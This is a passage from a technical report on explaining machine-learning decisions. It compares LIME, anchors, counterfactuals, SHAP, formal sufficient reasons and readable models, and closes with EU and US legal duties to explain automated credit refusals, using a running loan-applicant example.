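|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
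| Divided by four per difference | 0.12, 0.12, 0.2 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.2 |
| Limit of a very narrow neighbourhood | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 |

For One, the payment record moves from last place to first, although the model and the applicant stay the same. No single width suits both applicants. The narrowest setting is the most useful for Two, because it shows the full gain of 0.6 from a salary. For One, that setting amounts to removing one feature at a time, so salary and savings again get no credit.

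With numerical features, the sign of an effect can also change with the range used around the case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, fitted straight lines to a curve over different ranges around one point. The line sloped up for some ranges and down for others. Wachter et al. compare the problem to giving a driver directions north, where the best answer depends on how far the driver is going.

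LIME's Python software sets the width for tabular data at 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The textbook chapter finds no justification for the 0.75 and can only suggest trying several widths and seeing whether the explanations make sense. *BayLIME* (2020), which proposes a Bayesian version of LIME, warns that this strategy is open to error and bias. An analyst who adjusts the width until the explanation looks sensible is selecting for plausibility, and could reject a faithful explanation of a bad model because it looks wrong, as it ought to.

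### Why repeated runs disagree

Most models have too many possible inputs to try them all, so LIME fits its line to a random sample, and the line changes with the sample. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise", but later work contradicts this. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that instability between runs is the most frequent criticism in a literature of more than a thousand articles.

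*S-LIME* (2021) used LIME to explain one prediction by a random forest trained on breast cancer data. It repeated the procedure 100 times, each time using 1,000 samples and selecting the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently. Part of the variation came from the random samples, and Lasso, the feature-selection step, made it worse by sometimes picking up spurious features.

A narrower kernel makes the explanation more sensitive to sampling noise. *GLIME* (2023) traces the instability on images to the small default width of 0.25. At that width, the formula above gives a sample at distance 0.5 a weight of about 0.02, so a few close samples determine most of the fit. A wider kernel gives more samples substantial weight, but the explanation then describes a larger region around the case.

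Researchers have proposed several kinds of remedy:

- *More samples.* These reduce the noise, but *S-LIME* points out that it is hard to know how many are enough without repeating the experiment.
- *No random samples.* *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a variant that selects real training examples near the case. It gives the same answer every time, but the answer may be a poor one where there are few examples.
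- *Better-placed samples.* LIME's software for tables draws samples around the centre of the training data and ignores correlations between features. *GLIME* proposes sampling closer to the case, and *Green LIME* uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose which inputs to query.
- *A tuned width.* *OptiLIME* treats the choice of width as a trade-off and searches for a good compromise.
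- *A more flexible simple model.* *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the straight line with a non-linear model and reports significantly lower local error on all its datasets.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the variants, warns that improving one property often harms another. Stability is a poor goal by itself, since a method that always returned the same list would be perfectly stable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that linear LIME gave nearly identical coefficients across runs, but scored only 0.297 for fidelity on a dataset of California house prices, compared with 0.960 for a tree-like replacement. The paper attributes much of the linear version's stability to its inflexibility. This does not necessarily contradict *S-LIME*, because the 2026 paper's similarity score depends mostly on the largest coefficients, while *S-LIME* counted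 which features made the top five.

### Anchors: rules that state where they apply

A LIME explanation does not show how far its neighbourhood extends. In one example, LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight because a film review said "not bad". A reader might then expect "not" to count as positive in other reviews, including one that says "not good". To prevent such mistakes, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the weighted sum with a rule. In this example, the rule is that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model will almost certainly classify it as positive.

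An anchor is a list of conditions that the case meets and that nearly fix the model's decision. It has two measures of quality, both relative to a chosen distribution D of inputs:

- *Precision* is the share of inputs meeting the conditions that get the same decision as the case: prec(R) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z meets R).
- *Coverage* is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions: cov(R) = P(z meets R).

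The method looks for the rule R with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least a threshold τ, usually 0.95. It can only estimate precision from samples, so it requires high confidence that the true precision meets the threshold. The search starts from a rule with no conditions and adds one at a time. It keeps several promising rules at each step and uses its queries mainly on those that are hard to tell apart.

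If the eight loan applicants are equally likely, some possible rules for Applicant Two's refusal are:

| Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1 |
| No salary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No salary, clean record | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No salary, no savings | 1 | 0.25 |
| No salary, no savings, clean record | 1 | 0.125 |

The fourth rule is the anchor. Each added condition can only exclude inputs, so coverage never rises as a rule grows. Precision rises only if the condition excludes a larger share of the inputs that get the other decision than of those that get the same one. Adding "clean record" to "no salary" excludes one approved applicant and one refused applicant, so precision stays at 0.5. Raising the precision threshold can only eliminate rules, so the best available coverage falls or stays the same. This is why higher precision usually means narrower coverage. For Applicant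 One, the single condition "has a salary" is enough for approval, with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5, and "has savings" has the same precision and coverage.

Both measures depend on D. If half of all applicants have both salary and savings and the other half have neither, "no salary" alone predicts refusal with a precision of 1 and becomes Two's anchor. The rule would then be wrong about an applicant with savings but no salary. A stricter approach, covered in the next section, requires rules that hold for every possible input.

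Near a decision boundary, anchors can become too specific to be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000. The anchor for this prediction needed nine of twelve possible conditions, and a reader could learn little from it except that the case was borderline. They suggest that a LIME explanation may be better in such cases.

Their user study applied this view's standard by testing whether people could predict the model. Twenty-six students saw explanations, then predicted the model's output for new cases or answered "I don't know". On an income dataset, students who had seen one anchor were right whenever they made a prediction, while those who had seen one LIME explanation were right 68% of the time. The anchor group made predictions for only 43% of cases, against 89% for the LIME group, but took less than half as long over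 each. Anchors mainly helped people to recognise when they did not know. On a dataset about reoffending, however, both groups scored about 98% after one explanation, and on the income data LIME was slightly ahead after two, at 90% to 87%.

### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest different outcome

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without disclosing how the model works. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

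To find such a statement, they look for an input x′ that solves

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises distance from the real case. In practice, they find the best x′ for one value of λ and then increase λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their recommended distance is

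d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies. A change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences tends to concentrate the change in a few features, while squared differences spread it over many.

They tested this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the answers included impossible earlier grades of −1.6 and 8.4. With the recommended distance, the answers changed only the exam score, except that for both Black students in the sample they also changed race to white. This showed that the predictions for those two students depended on race. However, a counterfactual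 that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

Their optimiser used the network's internal gradients, so this version is not strictly model-agnostic. Other software searches using only queries to the model. DiCE, a widely used library, offers random and genetic searches, among others. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) found that the random search performed better overall than the alternatives it tried.

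### Judging a counterfactual

Researchers judge counterfactuals on several properties:

- *Validity*: the changed input really does get the desired output.
- *Proximity*: the change is small, as measured by d(x, x′).
- *Sparsity*: the change involves few features.
- *Plausibility*: an input like x′ could occur in reality.
- *Actionability*: the person could actually make the change.

For Applicant Two, adding either a salary or savings gives 0.9. Both answers are valid and change one feature by the same amount, so the objective scores them equally and the software returns whichever it finds first. If Two hears only about savings, Two might spend years building them up and turn down a steady job that would have worked just as well.

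Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, which they find by starting the search from different random points. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) describes how DiCE makes diversity part of the objective. Two would then be told "a salary or savings", which is the rule the model follows, and could choose the easier option. The tie is therefore a problem only for a method that must return a single answer.

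The properties can also conflict. If every real applicant has either both salary and savings or neither, a counterfactual that changes only one of them describes a person who doesn't exist. The only plausible counterfactual changes both, so it is less sparse and further from the original. Plausibility matters even more for images, where a tiny change can alter a model's answer. Such a change is valid and close to the original, but it is useless as an explanation when it is too small for a person to see.

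Whether a counterfactual is actionable depends on facts outside the model. Wachter and colleagues avoid modelling causes because they consider this too difficult to do accurately and to explain to lay people. They admit that this can undermine the advice, for example when an applicant earns more by changing career, which alters other entries on the form. A lender may also replace the model before the applicant returns, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period.

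Counterfactuals and local fits provide different information. In the example with the curve, suppose a person wants a score below −10. One of the local lines predicts that an input of −2.5 would achieve this, but the true score there is 91.5. The counterfactual input, 2.15, does achieve it. But it describes only that point, while a local line is meant to approximate the model at all nearby points. Conti and colleagues note that a counterfactual for one case gives no general information about the model.

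### Comparing the methods on the same data

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME with two other query-based methods on 32 datasets: Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average. They explained predictions by three types of model and allowed LIME and Kernel SHAP 200 samples per explanation. The table gives the range of average results across groups of models with different accuracy, using only cases that all three models classified correctly.

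| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (−1 to 1, higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Average sensitivity to small input changes (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

LIME looks unfaithful but steady, though these results may not apply to the method in general. Pereira and colleagues think the faithfulness test may inflate feature ablation's score, because the test changes features and records the effect, much as ablation does. They also set LIME's kernel width to 0.1 for every dataset, when the usual default would be at least 1.5, and suspect that LIME's sensitivity to this setting explains its erratic faithfulness. Their version of LIME kept all the features instead of selecting a few, so its explanations lacked the brevity that is one of the method's main attractions.

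Other comparisons rank the methods differently. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, and that scores derived from DiCE's counterfactuals were sometimes close to a random baseline. *ProfileXAI* (2025) found SHAP faithful but less robust, and concluded that LIME offered the best balance. In that study, anchors gave the shortest explanations, using three or four features out of 13 or 16, compared with about eight for SHAP. The studies define stability differently, so a ranking under one definition is weak evidence for the ranking under another.

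Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared how different types of explanation affect people's decisions. Each of 288 participants decided eight loan applications with no AI, an AI's prediction alone, or a prediction and one type of explanation. Feature scores did not improve accuracy more than the other kinds of help did. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand.

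## The view that approximate explanations are not good enough

SHAP and LIME usually estimate their numbers from a sample of queries, and an anchor with a precision of 0.95 can be wrong about one in twenty of the inputs it covers. Two groups of researchers consider such errors unacceptable when a decision can harm someone's health or take away their liberty. One group wants explanations that come with a proof, while the other wants institutions to replace the black boxes used for these decisions with models that people can read.

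### Reasons that guarantee the decision

The first group includes the computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and Adnan Darwiche, who treat explanation as a problem in logic. Their basic explanations are sets of features without numbers. Write d(x) for the model's decision on applicant x. A set of features S is sufficient if

d(x on S, z elsewhere) = d(x) for every possible input z

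so that nothing in the other features can change the decision. It is a *sufficient reason*, or abductive explanation, if this guarantee also fails as soon as any feature leaves the set. A *contrastive reason* is a minimal set of features that could change the decision if they took other values while the rest stayed the same:

d(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ d(x) for at least one input z

For the loan model, where A is a salary, B is savings and C is a clean payment record, the reasons are:

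| | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant One (approved) | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
| Applicant Two (refused) | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |

Applicant One's salary guarantees approval whatever the other entries are, and so do Applicant One's savings. Reversing the approval would require changing both. A contrastive reason must contain at least one feature from each sufficient reason, because reversing a decision means removing every guarantee that supports it. Each kind of reason can therefore be worked out from the other.

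"Minimal" has two meanings here. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a salary, or who has both savings and a clean record. For Applicant One, {A} and {B, C} would both be sufficient reasons, since neither contains an unnecessary feature, but {A} is smaller. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call the weaker property (no unnecessary features) subset-minimality and the stronger one (the fewest possible features) cardinal minimality.

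### The score and the decision

The payment record appears in none of these reasons, yet its Shapley value for Applicant One is 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 to be divided. Both results are correct, because the Shapley values explain the score, which the record raises by 0.2, while the sufficient reasons explain the approval, which the record cannot affect. If we instead divide an output that is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, salary and savings get 0.5 each and the record gets 0.

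Someone who wants to know what secured the loan should therefore ask for an explanation of the decision. That is enough for the loan model, but not for every model. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that exact Shapley values can credit irrelevant features even when they explain a classifier's yes-or-no output. They call a feature irrelevant to a case if it belongs to none of the case's sufficient reasons.

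Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four yes-or-no features. Their function works like an alarm that sounds when its switch is on and exactly one of three sensors has tripped. In the case they explain, the switch is on, no sensor has tripped and the alarm is silent. The only sufficient reason for the silence is that none of the three sensors has tripped, since the alarm would then be silent whether the switch was on or off.

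They calculated Shapley values by averaging over all 16 possible inputs. Each sensor gets −0.12, but the switch gets 0.17, the largest value of the four. The alarm sounds for 3 of the 16 inputs, all with the switch on, so learning that the switch is on doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. But the switch has no bearing on the silence once the sensor readings are known. The interventional and conditional versions of SHAP agree here because the features are independent, so choosing between them does not help.

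Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every function of four yes-or-no features except the two that always give the same answer, which left 65,534 functions with 16 cases each. The last column below shows their counts of problems divided by the total number of cases.

| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.67% | 75% |
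| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The first problem is nearly universal, but the worst one, which the alarm illustrates, is rare. The survey also gives every possible truth table equal weight. Most follow no pattern that anyone would expect a trained model to learn, so the percentages do not estimate how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

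Some of the other counterexamples are weaker than the alarm example because they depend on how the analyst numbers the classes. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) describes a classifier with two features and three classes, numbered 0, 3 and 4. The first feature alone guarantees class 3, yet it gets a Shapley value of zero, while the irrelevant second feature gets 0.5. If the analyst records 1 for class 3 and 0 for any other class, the values become 0.5 and zero, as they should. The same change does not fix the alarm example, where swapping the two classes only reverses the signs of the Shapley values. The problem also extends beyond yes-or-no features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents a continuous regression model in which the only relevant feature gets zero.

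### Replies to the critique

One reply is that SHAP measures a different quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that attributions can disagree "without either method being erroneous", for example when only the baseline differs. On this reading, the 0.17 for the alarm's switch correctly describes average outputs, and its positive sign means that the switch made an alarm more likely.

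Marques-Silva and Huang reject the argument from signs because the switch plays no part in keeping the alarm silent and cannot set it off by itself. They are right that the largest number will mislead a reader who takes it to mark the main cause of the silence. But that reader is misinterpreting a correct number. The number is also consistent with Shapley's null player condition, which requires a value of zero only for features that never make a difference to any group. The switch makes a difference whenever exactly one sensor has tripped.

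A well-chosen baseline can remove the problem. Someone who asks why the alarm is silent is probably thinking of a situation in which it would have sounded, such as one with the switch on and one sensor tripped. With that baseline, the sensor gets −1 and the switch gets zero. A baseline with the switch off and one sensor tripped works badly, because the alarm is silent in both situations and there is no difference to explain, yet the switch gets 0.5 and the sensor −0.5.

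Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, take a more general position that partly supports both sides. They regard explanations as statistics that summarise complicated functions. A mean is not wrong just because it omits the maximum, but whoever publishes a statistic should say which question it answers. They complain that research papers seldom discuss this.

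Other defenders point to SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a paper that justifies using SHAP by its "demonstrated effectiveness" and by discoveries reported in leading journals. The same paper counts more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions that rest on SHAP. A record of discoveries is some evidence that the scores help scientists find promising variables, but much weaker evidence that a particular patient's scores identify what determined that patient's diagnosis.

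The critics have also proposed a repair. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the fault to the game and not to Shapley's formula. In the new game, a group of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise:

v(S) = 1 if fixing S guarantees d(x), and 0 if it does not

The alarm's three sensors then get 1/3 each and its switch gets zero. Irrelevant features always get zero, and relevant ones always get a positive score. However, the new scores no longer show the direction or size of an effect. Applicants One and Two both get 0.5 for salary, 0.5 for savings and zero for the record, although the lender approved one and refused the other.

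Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with those of nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the repaired scores, on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They measured agreement between the two top-five lists of features on a scale from 0 to 1. When they ranked SHAP's features by their signed scores, average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about irises to zero on the digits, and it was 0.21 or lower on six of the eleven datasets. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation. That is too strong for the irises, although some agreement is almost unavoidable there because the dataset has only four features. The comparison shows that the two scores differ in practice, but not which is better for a user, because it didn't include a task for users to perform.

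### What a proof requires

To prove that a set is sufficient, one must show that every input that matches the case on that set gets the same decision. For Applicant One's salary, there are only four such inputs. With thirty yes-or-no features and a reason that contains five of them, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, and with unrestricted numerical features there are infinitely many.

Researchers therefore usually translate the model into logical formulas and give them to an automated solver, which searches for an input that keeps the values of the chosen features but changes the decision. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the chosen set is sufficient. To find a minimal set, the program starts with all the features and tries dropping them one by one. For Applicant One it can drop the salary, because savings and a clean record still guarantee approval. It cannot then drop the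 savings, but it can drop the record, which leaves {B}. If it tries dropping the savings first, it ends with {A}.

This translation requires access to the model's internal structure, so producing the proof normally means giving up the main advantage of model-agnostic methods. An applicant or outside auditor who can only query the model cannot produce a proof unless the model is very small or they already know something about its form. Even for a developer with full access, the solver may take too long on a large network.

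Létoffé and colleagues describe a model-agnostic version that checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs and their outputs. The result is exact for that sample but can be false for other inputs. If a lender's sample contained only applicants with all three features and applicants with none, every applicant in it with a clean record would have a loan, and the method would report {C} as a sufficient reason for Applicant One's approval. {C} is not sufficient, because Applicant Two has a clean record and was refused.

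### Accepting a small risk of error

Strict reasons can also be too long to help. A rare combination of values may be enough to break a guarantee, and the reason then needs an extra feature to exclude it. In response, researchers have relaxed the definition in several ways. A probabilistic sufficient reason only has to preserve the decision with probability δ or more when the other features vary:

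P(d(z) = d(x) | z = x on S) ≥ δ

With δ = 1 and every input possible, this is the strict definition again. Anchors use a similar condition, which they test by sampling.

A lower threshold can produce strange results. Six of the eight possible loan applicants are approved, so if all eight are equally likely and δ = 0.75, the empty set is sufficient for Applicant One, and the explanation would be that most applicants get a loan. Fixing more features can also make the decision less certain. The alarm is silent for 13 of its 16 inputs (81%), but for only 5 of the 8 inputs in which the switch is on (63%). At a threshold of 0.8, the empty set would be sufficient to explain the silence, but the switch alone would not. A program that drops features one at a time can therefore miss a smaller sufficient set.

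Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish two other relaxations. A *baseline* sufficient reason preserves the decision when the remaining features take the values of one reference input, and checking this takes a single query. A *robust* sufficient reason preserves the decision for every change to the remaining features within a fixed distance of the case. Its guarantee covers only small changes, and proving it for a neural network still requires access to the network's internals.

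### Replacing the black box

The second group thinks that even a proved explanation of a black box does not solve the main problem. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanatory model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected may not know whether it is wrong in their case.

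This argument works best against explanations that imitate a model, such as a short decision tree fitted to a network's outputs, and less well against partial explanations. "Your salary was enough for approval, whatever else you entered" is exactly true of Applicant One, yet it could not replace the loan model because it doesn't cover people without a salary. Rudin also objects that explanations may leave out too much to make sense of the decision, and this does apply to partial ones. A map of the pixels that influenced an image classifier shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them, and the maps for two quite different labels can look almost the same.

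Rudin's positive argument relies on the Rashomon set, which contains every model f in a chosen family with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where L is the error, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept. Data are finite and noisy, so many different models often fall within this limit, and the larger and more varied the set, the likelier it is to include a readable one. This is a reason to search, and does not prove that a readable model exists for every problem. Rudin's leading example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately on data from Florida.

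The two groups do not fully agree. Marques-Silva (2024) included a "myth of interpretability" among the topics of a course on explainable AI. The decision tree in the alarm example shows one reason to doubt that readable models explain themselves. Its path for the silent case tests all four features, so a person who simply reads the path will list the switch among the reasons, although the sensors are enough. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human readability from computational interpretability, which means that a computer can find explanations efficiently. By the second standard, even a vote between two linear models is hard to explain, although each model is easy to read.

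### What readable models cost in accuracy

Much of the evidence concerns generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A reader can plot each feature's curve to see how that feature affects the score. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. The *explainable boosting machine* builds its curves from many small decision trees.

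Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), predicted deaths among 14,199 pneumonia patients. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An additive model with pairwise terms scored 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves showed that it treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Asthma patients had done better because hospitals treated them more intensively, so sending them home based on the model's predictions would have been dangerous. The doctors could see the fault in the curves and correct that term, but they could not have detected it from the AUC.

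In *InterpretML* (2019), Nori, Jenkins and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.928 for an explainable boosting machine on census data about income. XGBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, scored 0.927 and logistic regression 0.907. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on twenty datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

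Other 2025 results are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, ranked the explainable boosting machine below the leading boosted-tree methods. Rankings do not show how large the differences are, and a lender might accept a small one for a model that staff can check. The standard of comparison has also risen. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that learns from many artificial datasets to make predictions for new tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that, on classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. A readable model that equals boosted trees may therefore still fall short of the best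 available prediction. An institution would have to test both on its own data to find out by how much.

### Where a readable model is not available

These comparisons use columns such as age and blood pressure, which are each meaningful. A short formula over pixels would be neither accurate nor informative, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. For images, Rudin proposes building readable steps into the network, such as identifying a bird by comparing it with parts of birds from the training images. The user can check these comparisons, but learned calculations that nobody can easily read still determine what counts as similar.

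Bassan, Eliav and Gur tried a different compromise for images and text. They trained networks to produce both a decision and a small set of input features that should be sufficient for it. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the other features changed, and it is penalised if the decision changes or the set is large. They report that their sets were smaller or more faithful than those from the methods they compared, at similar predictive accuracy. The penalties encourage sufficiency but do not guarantee it, and a set of pixels does not show why those pixels led to the decision.

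Both solutions require control over how the model is built. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system or a rejected loan applicant cannot retrain the model or replace it with a rule list. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. This rule would put the burden on the institutions that choose the systems. Until such a rule exists, people outside those institutions can often only query the model and estimate the reasons for its decisions from its outputs.

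## Explainability as a requirement to be scored and certified

The law can oblige a lender to explain its decision to a rejected applicant, so the applicant does not always have to rely on queries. Regulators, auditors and risk managers treat explainability as a property of a deployed system that the responsible organisation should document, along with accuracy, robustness and fairness. They need to know who owes an explanation to whom, what it must contain, and whether the system still meets the standard after an update. The answers to the first two questions come from legislation and court rulings. To answer the third, statisticians and auditing firms have proposed scores that describe a whole model.

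### What EU privacy law requires after an automated refusal

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right applies at least to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The wording does not specify how much a company must reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a fairly detailed answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

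An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges of data assigned the same value. The expert also thought she should see a year of other scores from the same calculation, so that she could check hers.

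The Court of Justice set a different standard:

- The person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- In a case like this one, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

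The last point describes a counterfactual explanation, such as telling Applicant Two that either a salary or savings would have secured the loan. The Court says this form is acceptable but does not exclude others, so a list of feature scores might also be acceptable if an ordinary person could follow it.

The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful. A lender would breach this requirement if it told Applicant One, who has all three features, that the clean payment record secured the loan, however clear that explanation was. But the judgment sets no test for faithfulness. The customer's case shows why one matters, since the explanation she received contradicted the decision.

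Her right to an explanation exists mainly so that she can contest the decision, which she cannot do effectively without knowing the reasons. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), does not bind the Court but goes slightly further than the corresponding passage of the judgment. It says that people should understand both which of their data the company used and how it used them.

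Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow this.

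### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that score people's credit. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, divide the explanation duties into three layers. Article 11 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to prepare technical documentation. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions for the deployer, such as a bank that uses the system. These instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limitations, how to interpret its outputs and how people can oversee it. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain individual decisions to the people they affect.

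According to the amended text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a markup by the law firm Osborne Clarke, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, but not critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It may therefore add most when a loan officer makes the decision with the help of a score, since Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR mainly covers decisions with no human involvement.

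In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain most of the high-risk duties, because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Who must explain to whom | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for those that fall under product legislation in Annex I |
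| Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | 2 August 2026, on a plain reading |

Article 86 is in a later chapter, on enforcement and remedies, which the amending regulation did not postpone. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general application date is still August 2026.

The right may nevertheless be of little use for now. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts systems that were on the market before the Chapter III duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption covers every credit-scoring system now in use. A refused applicant in late 2026 therefore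 has a stronger claim under the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated.

The Act also leaves open which technique, if any, a company must use. Scholars dispute whether the Act requires explainable-AI methods at all, according to Krutský, Němeček and colleagues in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*. A bank with a readable scorecard could probably meet Article 86 without such methods, but a bank with a large neural network would find this much harder.

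### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, in an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders cannot meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act itself, so it remains even if a regulator withdraws or rewrites its guidance on algorithms.

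The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These are two baselines in this report's terms. Both methods rely on a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor. The loan formula doesn't award points separately, because a salary adds nothing for someone who has savings. The lender would therefore first need an attribution method such as SHAP.

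Suppose the lender compares Applicant Two with the three possible applicants who score 0.7, the lowest passing score. Applicant Two's average Shapley values are −0.3 for salary, −0.3 for savings and 0.2 for the payment record. The notice would truthfully list the missing salary and savings as reasons, but Applicant Two might conclude that a loan requires both, when either would be enough. The commentary does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can satisfy the law without giving the advice that a counterfactual would.

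### Importance and response curves for a whole model

A risk manager cannot tell from the reasons for individual refusals how the model treats applicants in general. System-level scores draw mostly on two older techniques. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001, and Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence in the same year.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when it loses the information in one feature. The analyst shuffles that feature's column, so that each applicant receives a value from a randomly chosen applicant, and measures the error again:

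importance of feature k = error with column k shuffled − error with the original data

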